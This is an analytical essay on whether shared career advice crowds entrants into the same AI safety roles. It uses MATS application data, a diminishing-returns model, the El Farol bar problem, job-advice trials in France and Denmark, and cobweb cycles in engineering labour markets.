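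One experienced hiring manager defended this arrangement, arguing that he could teach a technical person to manage people adequately but could not teach a professional manager enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics agreed, and described a class of non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation who had all dropped out. This is a good reason to choose researchers as research managers, but a much weaker reason to choose them as heads of operations or grantmakers for policy work.

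Entrants also have their own reasons to prefer research. Most organisers of university AI safety groups study computer science or a related subject, and want to be researchers because they are qualified for it and it usually pays better. Zurek adds that researchers in AI safety have more status than people who run organisations, the reverse of most companies and governments. Even without career advice, a field like this would probably attract too many junior researchers.

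The new programmes will help to separate these explanations. In 2026 MATS opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If many strong people apply, a lack of places was holding them back, but if the places stay empty, too few strong people want the work or hear about it.

In the meantime, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that rejection letters should suggest a next step suited to each person. The author's colleagues and friends tend to think of fellowships as a ladder from introductory to advanced, which the author considers reasonable but incomplete. The ladder doesn't show whether someone is better suited to policy or operations than to research, so a person who fails to get into MATS and applies to a less selective research programme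 may be pursuing the wrong kind of work.

### Do applicants bunch on the same research agendas?

MATS publishes the best data on what applicants choose. Applicants could pick more than one research track, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Track | Applicants who picked it | Share of all applicants | Share of all offers | Chance of an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 85% | 6.4% |
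| Theory | 687 | 31% | 29% | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 13% | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 16% | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 5% | 2.2% |

Three quarters of applicants picked empirical research, which mostly means experiments on existing AI models. Most of the places were in that track too, so competition was no worse there than elsewhere. Applicants who picked it had the best chance of an offer, at 6.4%, compared with 3.7% (19 of 520) for those who left it out. On these figures, avoiding the popular track to face less competition would have been a mistake.

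The figures don't show whether a fellow who had picked several tracks got an offer for the empirical one, and the people who left it out may have been weaker applicants for other reasons. The figures also come from a research fellowship, so they can't show how many entrants wanted something other than research. But mentors seem at least as concentrated in empirical work as applicants are. This looks more like applicants going where there are places than like herding, though the mentors could themselves be herding.

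A track is also broader than a research agenda. Empirical research includes interpretability, which studies how models work internally, as well as control and tests of dangerous capabilities. MATS found that interpretability mentors favour mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on control and oversight favour software engineering and the ability to work with others. Two applicants who both pick "empirical" may therefore be competing for different places. If most empirical applicants want interpretability, it could have far more applicants per place than control, and the table would not show the difference.

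MATS could check this easily by counting applications per place for each mentor and grouping them by agenda, since 804 applicants each chose which mentors to apply to in the last stage. The count would need to include Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher whom 80,000 Hours once advised. He runs a separate admissions process, and MATS leaves him out of its comparisons between mentors.

The supply of projects is easier for outsiders to study. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in late 2026 and labelled each one by research theme. The agendas mentors offer limit what fellows can work on, but these lists don't show which agendas applicants would have chosen. Labelling applications the same way could show whether entrants are more concentrated in particular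 themes than mentors are.

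## When does a ranking defeat itself?

The value of adding one more person to a problem falls as more people work on it, so a ranking that was right when published can become wrong once enough readers act on it. How many readers that takes depends largely on how many people were already in the field. A model with two imaginary problems makes that number easy to calculate.

### Two problems and a crowd

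Let S be the size of a problem, combining scale and solvability from the three-factor formula, and let N be the number of people already working on it. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds S/N. Problem A has S = 100 and 1,000 people, while problem B has S = 10 and 50 people. One more person adds 0.10 units of good in A and 0.20 in B, so B ranks first.

Fifty people then join B, bringing it to 100. The next person adds 10/100, or 0.10, the same as in A. The fifty-second newcomer would do slightly more good in A, although only the number of people working on B has changed.

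Adding up S/N for each newcomer gives the good that a whole group does. If *x* people join a field of N, the sum is approximately:

S × ln((N + *x*) ÷ N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 100 people all join B, they add 10 × ln(150 ÷ 50), or 11.0. If they all join A, they add 100 × ln(1,100 ÷ 1,000), or 9.5. They would add the most by splitting up so that the last person to join each field adds the same amount.

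| Newcomers | All join B | All join A | Best split | Number in B under the best split | Loss if all join B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 50 | none |
| 100 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 55 | 7% |
| 300 | 19.5 | 26.2 | 29.5 | 73 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 136 | 60% |

If 50 newcomers all join B, the top-ranked problem, they lose nothing compared with the best split between A and B, and 100 lose little. If 300 all join B, they lose a third of the benefit and would have done better to all join A. Everyone joining A and everyone joining B are equally good at about 150 people. B accounts for 10 of the 110 units of size in the two problems together, so after the first 50 people, only about one in eleven further newcomers should join it. The best split of 300 people therefore puts 227 in A, the second-ranked problem.

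The ranking was correct that B was the best choice for the next person. The loss comes from using that claim about one person as advice for 300 people.

If the top problem has N people, and one more person does *r* times as much good there as in the runner-up, the lead disappears after (*r* − 1) × N more people join. B had a twofold lead and 50 people, so 50 more people were enough to erase its lead. With a tenfold lead, 450 would have had to join. The published list doesn't show how large the leads are.

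### A list that changes slowly

If people chose one after another, each knowing how many had already chosen A and B, the first 50 would join B and most of the rest would join A. This would produce the best split without anyone planning it. But many real readers decide within the same few months, using a list whose order may not change for years.

Suppose 200 people a year follow the list and staff revise it every December. In the first year all 200 join B, which then has 250 people and a marginal value of 0.04. Staff correctly put A first. A should stay first until it has 2,500 people, which takes seven and a half years. People could move from B to A sooner, but they would lose some of what they had learned.

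Revising the ranking more often would help less than it seems, because readers take about two years on average to act on the advice. If 100 readers a year set out to work on B, and staff change the order as soon as the fiftieth arrives, another 200 are already on their way. B would end up with 300 people, although the two problems were equal when it had 100. To avoid this, staff would have to count the people preparing to enter a field as well as those already in it.

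### The bar in Santa Fe

Shared advice can fail even when people update it promptly, as a puzzle about a bar shows. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar, based on El Farol in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people go, and would rather have stayed at home if it is more crowded. They can't consult each other beforehand and know only the past attendance.

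If a radio presenter tells all 100 people to go this Thursday, they all go and the bar is too full. If she tells them to stay at home, the bar is empty on a night when any of them would have enjoyed it. She can't fix this with a better forecast. If everybody believes her, 100 people come when she predicts 35, and nobody comes when she predicts 80.

Her advice can still be good if few people follow it. Suppose 40 people go regardless of what she says. If 15 others follow her advice, 55 go and she was right to send them. If 30 follow it, 70 go and she was wrong.

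Arthur then ran computer experiments to see what people would do without a presenter. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each of 100 simulated people a few at random. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance never settled on one number, but it always came to average 60. At any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, although the people using each kind kept changing. Regular patterns soon disappeared. If the bar was busy every third week, for example, people who noticed this stayed away that week.

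He explained the balance by supposing that 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, so that only about 30 people came. Rules that predicted about 30 would then build up a good record, more people would act on them, and attendance would rise again.

The experiments worked because people had different rules. If everyone in Arthur's model had the same rules, they would also have the same record of successes, pick the same rule and do the same thing, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets concludes more generally that a forecasting model used by everyone invalidates itself, and that any stable state needs lasting differences between people.

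Random choice could produce the differences. If each person went to the bar with a probability of 60%, between 50 and 70 people would usually come. This works even better in the two-problem model, because the value of a career falls gradually as a field fills up, while an evening at the bar goes from good to bad at 60 people. If each of 100 newcomers joined B with a probability of 55%, about 45 to 65 of them would usually end up there. On average they would do only about 0.01 units less good than the 11.8 units from the best split. Nobody has to randomize deliberately to get a rough spread like this, because people with different skills, contacts and information will often choose differently anyway, provided that the same advice doesn't override those differences.

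Career choices are also harder to balance than visits to the El Farol bar. The simulated people in Arthur's model learn the attendance every week and can correct a mistake the next time, and they reach a balance through this repetition. Someone entering AI safety makes a career choice only once or twice, without knowing how many others are making the same one.

People who try to pick whatever is unpopular face the same trouble. Arthur writes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised his puzzle in 1997 as the Minority Game, in which players win by choosing the less popular of two options. Todd's advice to spot the next neglected problem "ahead of the crowd" gives readers a similar task. The advice can work for someone with private knowledge of a field, but no published method for joining the minority can work for everyone who reads it.

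### What 80,000 Hours says about spreading out

In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, 80,000 Hours staff accept that a ranking can defeat itself. They write that if everyone followed their advice, "our list would need to be totally different". They would have to move a problem down if working on it became common sense, and they promise to "change our advice accordingly" if most of the world stops ignoring it. They therefore intend the ranking for a world in which few people follow it.

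80,000 Hours has made the same point about a path it recommended. In *Help build the effective altruism community*, its staff said they would not want everyone to do this work, "since then we'd only build a community and never do anything".

Todd (2016), in *The value of coordination*, had already argued that doing the most good becomes much more of a coordination problem for people who belong to a community. He developed the idea in a longer 80,000 Hours article, *Doing good together*, first published in 2018 and updated in 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Building the effective altruism community*. In what he calls "single-player" thinking, a person looks for the best option while assuming that everyone else's choices are fixed. This is often reasonable, but it goes wrong among people who share goals and respond to the same information.

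The article instead recommends the portfolio approach, in which people choose whatever work moves the community closest to its ideal spread of people across problems. Someone who thinks AI is more pressing than pandemics but has trained in medicine might therefore work on pandemics, because the community needs some people there and few others in it are as well prepared. The article's example is Greg Lewis, who trained as a doctor and chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason.

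The article even suggests a division of people, assuming that everyone agrees about the priorities:

- 40% in the most effective area
- 23% in the next one or two
- 15% across neglected areas that might later become the most important
- 12% in research on what the priorities should be
- 10% in areas with a high probability of success

80,000 Hours warns that these shares could easily be wrong by ten points or more. The shares also depend on the assumption that every area can absorb people equally well, and according to the article, an area where returns fall faster should get less. For this reason, Problem B's best share of 300 newcomers is only 24%, although it ranks first. Still, under the suggested division, most people would work on something other than the top problem, even though nobody disagrees about which problem that is.

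Diminishing returns are only one reason to spread out. The article argues that people who explore an unfamiliar problem produce information that others can use. Expertise takes years to build, so a community that starts early in several areas has more options later. Visible successes in areas such as global health also improve the community's reputation. As a very rough guide, the article says 5% to 30% of a community's resources should go into exploration, or 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000. Todd guessed that fewer people were exploring, because almost everyone clustered in the top couple of areas or stuck to problems that were already popular. He had no count behind this guess, but he was describing his own community as head of the advising organisation.

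People can also do more together by choosing different jobs. In *How can we best work together as a community*, Todd compares his choice to work at 80,000 Hours with his friend Matt's choice to earn money to give away. If both had chosen to earn, 80,000 Hours would not have existed. If both had worked there, it would have struggled to raise money and grown more slowly. A single ranking of the two jobs would have been wrong for one of them, whichever job it put first.

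This doesn't require people to think of themselves as parts of a larger agent. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Doing good together* (the same title Todd used) that some of the best ways of doing good need deliberate coordination, but that a theory that recognises only individual agents can account for them. In the model, an individual who expects 99 others to join B can work out that the last of 100 adds only 10/149, or 0.07, and choose A. But if all 100 make the same calculation, nobody joins B, which was the better choice for the first 50. They need some information or agreement that lets them make different choices from one another.

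The article on coordination argues for spreading out far more strongly than the list does, but probably fewer readers take it in, since 80,000 Hours lists it as a 40-minute read and most visits to the site are short. Todd also wrote that several areas probably did not yet offer the community similar returns, so people should still favour the top ones for now. The number of people in AI safety has grown a lot since he first wrote this.

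### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a field can use everyone who arrives. 80,000 Hours recognises that a group can be too large for a problem to absorb. Suppose B's few organisations can take on only 20 newcomers a year. If all 100 people prepare only for B, 20 get in and add 3.4 units, while the other 80 add nothing for now. If those 80 had gone to A instead, the total would have been 11.1 units. Some of them will move to A after B turns them down, so part of the loss is only a delay. But in a field with few supervisors, even a small group of newcomers can waste most of its effort.

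Very young fields can have the opposite problem, too few people. Todd expects returns to increase at first on an issue with fewer than 100 people, who may need colleagues, shared tools and a few organisations before anyone can do much. Returns that only hold steady at first also change the result. If each newcomer to B adds 0.20 until the field reaches 100 people, and returns become logarithmic only after that, all 100 newcomers should join B. If there are 300 newcomers and they all join B, the loss compared with the best split is 8%, not 34%. Spreading people evenly over ten tiny fields could be worse than sending them all to one if each field needs 50 people to get started.

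Early entrants to an uncertain field also help by finding out how large the problem is. Suppose B's size has a one-in-four chance of being 40 and is otherwise zero, so it still averages 10. If 100 newcomers have to choose immediately, they can still expect to add at most 11.8. If 20 join B first and find out its size, the other 80 can join B if it is 40 and A if it is zero, which raises the expected total to about 16.8. This supports putting a neglected, uncertain problem at the top of the list for the first few people and having the rest wait. The rest won't wait, though, if they all read the list at once and act on it.

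Differences in personal fit reduce the danger without any planning. Suppose half of the 100 newcomers, including Tomasz, the insurance pricer, are three times as good at A as at B, and the rest are equally good at both. At the start Tomasz would add about 0.30 in A and 0.20 in B, so he should choose A even though B ranks first. If everyone reasons like this, 50 people join each problem. The ranking does harm only if it persuades people like Tomasz to ignore their fit. But newcomers often have similar strengths, so a group made up mostly of computer science graduates could all follow their fit correctly and still choose the same problem.

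The model also leaves out people who would otherwise work on neither A nor B. The last of 300 people to join B adds only about 0.03, less than a third of what they would add in A. But if 80,000 Hours is roughly right about how much less good people do in familiar causes, and that person would otherwise have taken a job worth 0.001, joining an overcrowded B is still a large improvement. A ranking can therefore do much less good than a plan that spreads people out well, but much more than no advice at all.

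More careful advice may persuade fewer people. A simple message that sends 100 people to B produces 11.0 units. A careful message that splits them perfectly but puts off more than about nine of the 100 does worse. With 300 people, the careful message does better even if it puts off more than a third of them. An adviser with a small audience might reasonably choose the simple message, but should switch to the careful one as the audience grows. Not everyone who is put off is a loss, because some of them would have spent months applying for places that B did not have.

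### Is the audience small?

80,000 Hours' defence depends on its readers being few compared with the people who ignore it. They are few compared with the whole world, but the relevant comparison is with the field a reader joins. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people work on climate change or global health, about 1,000 research the alignment and control of AI, and only a handful work on how to treat digital minds. It says that only tens focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power, and another of its pages puts the number working on AI-enabled power grabs at a handful.

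Based on the rough estimates above, the advice might move a few dozen to a few hundred people into AI safety each year. The next table uses 100 as an example and applies S/N to each field as if all 100 people went there. The sizes in the last two rows are guesses at what "tens" and "a handful" mean.

| Field | People already there | Value of the next person after 100 arrivals, compared with before |
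|---|---|---|
| Climate change or global health | 1 million or more | over 99.9% |
| Alignment and control research | 1,000 | 91% |
| AI-enabled concentration of power | 30 | 23% |
| Digital minds | 5 | 5% |

For big fields, it is safe to assume that a ranking's readers won't much change the value of one more person. The assumption is fairly safe for alignment and control in any one year, though 100 extra people a year for ten years would halve the value of the next person. It fails for the smallest fields. Thirty more people would double the number working on concentration of power, the second problem on 80,000 Hours' list. Thirty people is about one in 19,000 of its newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, or one for every 44 calls it held that year.

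80,000 Hours describes its top three problems, which are loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics, as "nearly tied". In the model, two problems are tied when they have the same S/N, and the best way to divide newcomers between them is then in proportion to the number of people already there, not roughly equally as a reader might assume. With 1,000 people on one and 30 on the other, only about three of the next 100 newcomers should join the smaller field. For half of them to belong there, one more person today would have to do about two and a half times as much good in the smaller field as in the larger one.

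Todd expects increasing returns in small fields, which could justify sending far more than three people. A field of 30 might need another 70 before it works well. But this only justifies growing the field to a certain size, and readers can't tell from its position on a list when it has reached that size.

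## What do experiments on job advice show about crowding?

Economists have tested shared job advice on unemployed people in ordinary labour markets, in some cases by varying the share of people advised from town to town. None of the trials described here was about AI safety, but they measured how the advice affected both the people who followed it and those who competed with them for jobs.

### A trial that advised a few people

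In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller tested whether advice makes people search more widely. They invited 300 job seekers in the Edinburgh area to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks to search real vacancies. After three weeks, half of them began to see suggested occupations, which an algorithm chose based on the occupation each person said they preferred and statistics about which occupations people move between.

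The suggestions broadened the range of jobs people considered and brought them more interviews. Belot and colleagues found the largest effects among people who had searched narrowly and been out of work for a few months. In a 2016 piece for the World Economic Forum, they reported that participants also got more interviews from searching elsewhere.

According to What Works Growth's *Providing online advice to job seekers at low cost*, the estimated effect on finding a job, as opposed to getting an interview, was negative but not statistically significant, and the samples were small because many people had dropped out. Later studies of similar advice had mixed results. The same three economists found that suggestions helped the long-term unemployed find stable jobs, while a French team that encouraged people to use a private advice website found no effect on employment.

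The Edinburgh trial could not have detected crowding, because only about 150 people saw the suggestions in a labour market with many thousands of workers. Suppose a city's hotels have 20 vacancies for receptionists that most job seekers haven't thought of. If an adviser tells ten people, all ten might get jobs. If she tells 500, at most 20 will, and the rest will have spent time they could have spent on other applications. A trial with ten people measures how much the advice helps when hardly anyone else has it, but the same accurate advice would help each person less if everyone had it.

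### How researchers measure displacement

Another problem with most trials of job advice is that advised people may take jobs from the people they are compared with. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, and researchers help a random half write better applications. Of the 50 people they help, 25 get jobs, compared with 15 of the others. Without the help, 40 people would still have found jobs, about 20 in each half, so the help only moved about five jobs from one group to the other. Comparing the groups would suggest that it raised people's chances of getting a job from 30% to 50%, because the comparison counts both the helped group's gain and the other group's loss as benefits.

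To measure this displacement, researchers also need places where nobody got help. For *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues sorted 235 local employment areas in France into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then offered help to that share of its eligible job seekers, chosen at random.

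Eligible people were under 30, had at least a two-year college degree and had mostly been out of work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies. The government paid the agencies up to 2,100 euros per person, most of it only if the person found a job of at least six months and kept it. About 43% of those offered the programme took it up.

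The researchers compared how many people had a long-term job eight months later.

| Comparison | Difference in share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help, compared with similar people in areas with no programme | −2.1 points |
| People offered help, compared with similar people in areas with no programme | about +0.4 points |

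An ordinary trial would have measured only the 2.5-point gap, more than four fifths of which came from other people doing worse. The 2.1-point loss is only weakly significant, so the exact proportion is uncertain. Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 participants, 36 more had long-term jobs because of the programme, while among the roughly 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not take part, 48 fewer did. They warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, because the true figure could easily be zero. After 12 months, even the advantage over others in the same areas had disappeared. The programme seems to have helped some people find work a few months sooner while others waited longer.

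Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment, non-participants in the groups enrolled as the 2008 recession approached were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job. The researchers found no significant displacement in other places and periods. They found displacement among men but not women, which they had not expected and could not fully explain.

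The trial could not show that displacement grew as more people were offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten percentage points. The trial is good evidence that displacement happens, but weak evidence about how it changes with scale.

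### Why employers don't simply create more jobs

Crépon and colleagues explain displacement with a model of hiring. A firm hires until the last worker's output just covers the wage and the cost of filling the post. When people search better, posts become cheaper to fill, so firms open more. If each extra worker produces as much as the one before, firms keep opening posts until everyone's chances are back where they were, leaving no one worse off.

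But if managers or equipment are limited, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. In the model, *n* workers produce *a* × *n*^α in total, where *a* is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, doubling the workforce cuts the last worker's output by 29%. Firms then hire only a few more people, so part of the helped job seekers' gain comes at the expense of others. If the number of jobs is fixed, all of it does.

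### A trial that varied the share of people advised

The best evidence on scale comes from Denmark. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit on one day in March 2019. Recipients had to log in to the public employment website every week, and the researchers controlled part of the page they saw. One group saw the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they were already looking for. Another saw up to three alternative occupations that similar people had moved into. A third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

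The researchers advised no job seekers in ten municipalities, about 60% in 44 and about 90% in the other 44. Because people also look for work nearby, the researchers calculated the share advised across each person's own municipality and its neighbours, which ranged from 10% to 91%. They then tracked everyone's employment and earnings for a year.

The advice seemed to do little when the researchers ignored these differences. After a year, people who saw the number of vacancies had earned 1.9% more than the control group, and the other two groups had no significant gain. The results changed when they separated the areas by share.

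| Share of job seekers advised | Earnings of advised people compared with unadvised people in similar areas |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 8–9% higher in all three groups |
| 50% to 75% | 2.1% higher for people who saw vacancy numbers, no significant gain for the others |
| Over 75% | no significant gain in any group |

Unlike in France, people who did not get the advice were no worse off where more people got it. If anything, they earned slightly more. The pattern of applications may explain this. During the first four weeks, advised people in areas where few people got the advice applied for occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group did. Where most people got the advice, this advantage disappeared, because advised people were competing with each other and had left the other occupations less crowded. The difference weakened over the year, perhaps because people noticed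 the competition and changed their applications.

The next table shows how the total benefit changes with scale, using the researchers' straight-line estimates for people who saw alternative occupations and assuming that all the advice was of this kind. The figures are changes in a year's earnings compared with an area where nobody gets advice. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share advised | Each advised person | Each unadvised person | Average for all job seekers |
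|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +16,600 kroner | +800 | +2,400 |
| 50% | +9,300 | +4,000 | +6,600 |
| 75% | +4,700 | +5,900 | +5,000 |
| 90% | +2,000 | +7,100 | +2,500 |
| 100% | +100 | – | +100 |

The total gain is highest when about half of job seekers get the advice. Advising 90% does about as much good as advising 10%, and advising everyone achieves almost nothing. The gains for unadvised people are only weakly significant, but the peak stays at about half even if those gains are zero. The last row extrapolates, since no area had more than 91% of job seekers advised.

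There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. In every municipality where Altmann and colleagues advised anyone, they advised about 60% or more, so an advised person could be in a low-share area only by living next to one of the ten municipalities without advice. Only 10,746 people lived in low-share areas, so the largest gains rest on a small part of the sample. The researchers did check whether the areas were comparable, and found that the previous year's job seekers, who got no advice, did not earn significantly more or less in areas that later had a high share.

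The gains also look large for such a small change in behaviour. People who saw alternative occupations sent 27.1% of their applications to them, compared with 26.5% in the control group, a difference of about one application in every 160. It is hard to see how this could raise earnings by more than 8%. The website did not record every application, and the 27.1% is an average across all areas, which may explain some of the mismatch. The finding that gains shrink as more people get the advice is more believable than the exact size of the gains.

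### Advice that takes crowding into account

Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people who gain most from it. In low-share areas, alternative occupations increased working hours about four times as much for people whose usual occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people with better prospects. Vacancy numbers seemed to help most when prospects were already good. Seeing both kinds of advice was no better than seeing one, and two of the researchers have since registered a trial of offering several kinds at once with a third colleague, Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon (2024), in *The more, the better?*

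Another approach is to tell people how many others have applied. Laura Gee tested this in a large field experiment on LinkedIn, published in 2019. Altmann and colleagues cite her results, along with a 2021 study by Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, as evidence that people change how they search when they see this number. The effect on crowding depends on how they change. An applicant who sees that 400 people have applied might look elsewhere, or might conclude that the job is good. If most people react in the second way, showing the number would make crowding worse.

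A job recommender can also account for crowding directly. Suppose 100 similar graduates are choosing between two vacancies, and hiring any of them would do 10 units of good at employer X and 8 at employer Y. A recommender that ranks jobs only by value sends all 100 to X, and Y's post stays empty. One that divides each job's value by its number of applicants sends about 56 people to X and 44 to Y, which makes the value per applicant about 0.18 at both. Both posts get filled, and the total rises from 10 units to 18.

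The gain is this large only because Y would otherwise have found nobody. If 20 suitable people had applied to Y anyway, spreading out the graduates would save them some time but add little to the work done. A job board would also need to know how many people had applied for each job. Since people usually apply on employers' own websites, it might have to use clicks instead, which the 80,000 Hours board already counts.

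### What carries over to AI safety

In Denmark, the advantage of advice disappeared when about 70% to 75% of local job seekers received it. Nobody knows the equivalent share in AI safety. About 21% of employers' top candidates applied through the 80,000 Hours board, which is low by Danish standards, but many of the others had probably read the same articles. The Danish advice was also tailored, drawing on about 1,020 occupations, while every 80,000 Hours reader sees the same ranking. The small size of AI safety makes crowding more likely, because a fifth of applicants seeking the same few posts could crowd each other as much as a much larger share spread over hundreds of occupations.

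The amount of displacement depends on whether employers create more posts. In the French model, this depends on how quickly productivity falls as employers add staff, which can happen because the amount of management is fixed in the short run. Junior research posts in AI safety fit this description well because senior staff can each supervise only a few people, so a strong applicant for such a post will mostly replace another applicant.

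Grants could make it easier to add jobs in AI safety than in a French town during a recession. A funder who meets an excellent researcher can pay for a new post, and someone who founds an organisation may create ten. Displacement should therefore be much lower for founders, research managers and grantmakers than for junior researchers. However, funders need time to judge people, so in the first few months they may be hardly more able to add jobs than the French employers were.

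Most people in the French and Danish trials had no job, while many AI safety applicants do. If Tomasz loses a post on AI liability to someone with better advice, he still has his salary in Leeds, so he suffers less than a displaced job seeker in France. But the field could lose more. Unemployed people usually keep looking until they find work, and about 65% of the French control group had a job by 20 months. Tomasz might give up after two rejections and stay in insurance, and AI safety would then lose him permanently.

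The trials measure jobs and earnings, which works reasonably well when applicants are similar. In AI safety, one candidate may be far better than the next. If the person hired does 10 units of good and the runner-up would have done 4, the hire adds 6, even though the number of jobs has not changed. If the runner-up would have done 9, the hire adds only 1. Advice that helps employers find exceptional people could therefore be valuable even if everyone it helps into a job displaces someone else.

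The trials give little sign of such improvements in matching. In Denmark, hours rose at least as much as earnings for people who got one kind of advice in low-share areas, so hourly pay did not rise. In France, the programme had no significant effect on wages. But wages in ordinary jobs are a poor guide to the value of AI safety research, so this evidence is weak.

The trials differ from problem rankings most in the kind of advice they tested. Their participants were already looking for work, and the advice changed where or how they looked. A ranking can also persuade people who aren't job hunting to leave their careers, often a couple of years later, and a trial that follows unemployed people for a year can't measure that. The trials are better evidence about job boards and advisory calls. For rankings, they support the narrower conclusion that bringing in more applicants does not by itself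 create many jobs where something else limits hiring.

They also show a flaw in testing 80,000 Hours' calls with a lottery, because some of the winners' success could come at the losers' expense. Measuring this would require dividing applicants into separate groups, for example by specialism, and offering calls to one in five applicants in some groups and four in five in others. Even that might not give a clear answer, since AI safety has few specialisms and people move between them. The French researchers had 235 areas and still could not show that displacement grew with the share of people they helped.

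## Does the AI safety training pipeline go through boom and bust?

The job seekers in the French and Danish trials could start work as soon as someone hired them, but many people entering AI safety train first. By the time they finish, the shortage that attracted them may be over. If their disappointment then puts off the next group, the shortage can come back. Economists call these swings a cobweb cycle, after the pattern they trace on a supply-and-demand graph.

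### How the cycle works

*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) set out the theory for commodities. A farmer who sees high pork prices breeds more pigs, but sells them much later, when other farmers who did the same are also selling, which pushes the price down. The same reasoning applies to professions that take years to enter.

Suppose employers in a small country want 200 − 2*w* new engineers in each period, where *w* is the starting salary in thousands of dollars and a period is the length of an engineering course. The number of graduates is 20 + *d* × *w*, but here *w* is the salary one period earlier, when they enrolled, and *d* measures how strongly students respond to pay. In each period, the salary adjusts so that employers hire every graduate.

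If *d* is 1 and the salary starts at 80, 100 people enrol. When they graduate, employers will hire that many only at a salary of 50. Fewer students enrol at that salary, so 70 people graduate next time and the salary rises to 65. The swings get smaller until the salary settles at 60, where 80 people graduate and employers hire them all. If *d* is 2.5, supply and demand balance at a salary of 40, but if the salary starts even slightly above that, the swings get larger and larger.

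| Period | Graduates (*d* = 1) | Salary (*d* = 1) | Graduates (*d* = 2.5) | Salary (*d* = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80 | – | 44 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 130 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 108 | 46.25 |
| 3 | 85 | 57.5 | 136 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 78 | 61.25 | 100 | 49.8 |

Each period, the gap between the salary and its balancing level switches sign and is multiplied by *d* ÷ 2, where the 2 is how many fewer engineers employers want for each extra thousand dollars of salary. The swings die out if *d* is below 2, stay the same size if it is exactly 2, and grow if it is above 2. In general, the market settles only if students respond to pay less strongly than employers do. Ezekiel covered all three cases and added versions in which supply takes two or three periods to respond.

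This boom-and-bust cycle requires that training take time and that students judge careers by current pay. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains both conditions, drawing on a textbook by the Harvard economist George Borjas. It calls the second condition questionable, but also quotes Borjas's view that the evidence strongly supports such cycles, known as cobwebs, in many professions. It advises readers to average a profession's past inflation-adjusted earnings instead of looking only at the latest figure.

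In the model, this advice, unlike a problem ranking, works better as more people follow it. If every student in the country with *d* = 2.5 averaged the last two salaries, salaries of 44 and 35 would be followed by 40.6, 42.7, 37.9 and 39.6, and salaries would settle at 40.

### Do real professions behave like this?

The economist Richard Freeman applied the cobweb model to skilled workers in the 1970s. His *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) covered American physicists, and *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) used data on engineers from 1948 to 1972. He linked the supply of new engineers to conditions four or five years earlier, when they had enrolled, and assumed that each cycle corrected only part of the imbalance between supply and demand.

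Syverson's master's thesis, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988), repeated this analysis and extended it to 1986. First-year engineering enrolments fell in the early 1970s, rose to a record in 1982 and then declined again. Syverson's version of the model matched these changes closely. The most important influences on enrolment were national spending on research and development, and engineers' starting salaries compared with the incomes of other graduates.

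Physicists had a clear bust. Strassenburg (1970), in *Supply and demand for physicists*, reported more physicists than jobs and no sign of rapid improvement. At the same time, industrial employers complained that new PhDs were too specialised and looked down on applied research. A National Academies volume attributes the wider surplus of doctorates after the Vietnam War to a fall in military spending and a sudden cut in federal support for graduate students, just as the number of new doctorates peaked. The surplus took years to clear and hurt people who had trained expecting a good career.

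This is weaker evidence for a cobweb than it looks, because in the cobweb model students cause the swings by following current pay. Here, the government expanded demand and then cut it, which would have hurt recent graduates however carefully they had chosen. Long training also doesn't always produce a cycle. According to Syverson, the economist B. Peter Pashigian found no cobweb among American lawyers, whose numbers adjusted slowly, with long periods both in and out of balance.

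Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, challenged the idea that students look only at the present. An earlier version of their model, which the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* summarises, had four parts:

- Pay depends on the total number of engineers and on how much work there is for them.
- The number of entrants depends on the future earnings they expect, the appeal of other professions and the number of entrants the year before.
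- The total number of engineers is last year's number, minus those who left, plus the new entrants.
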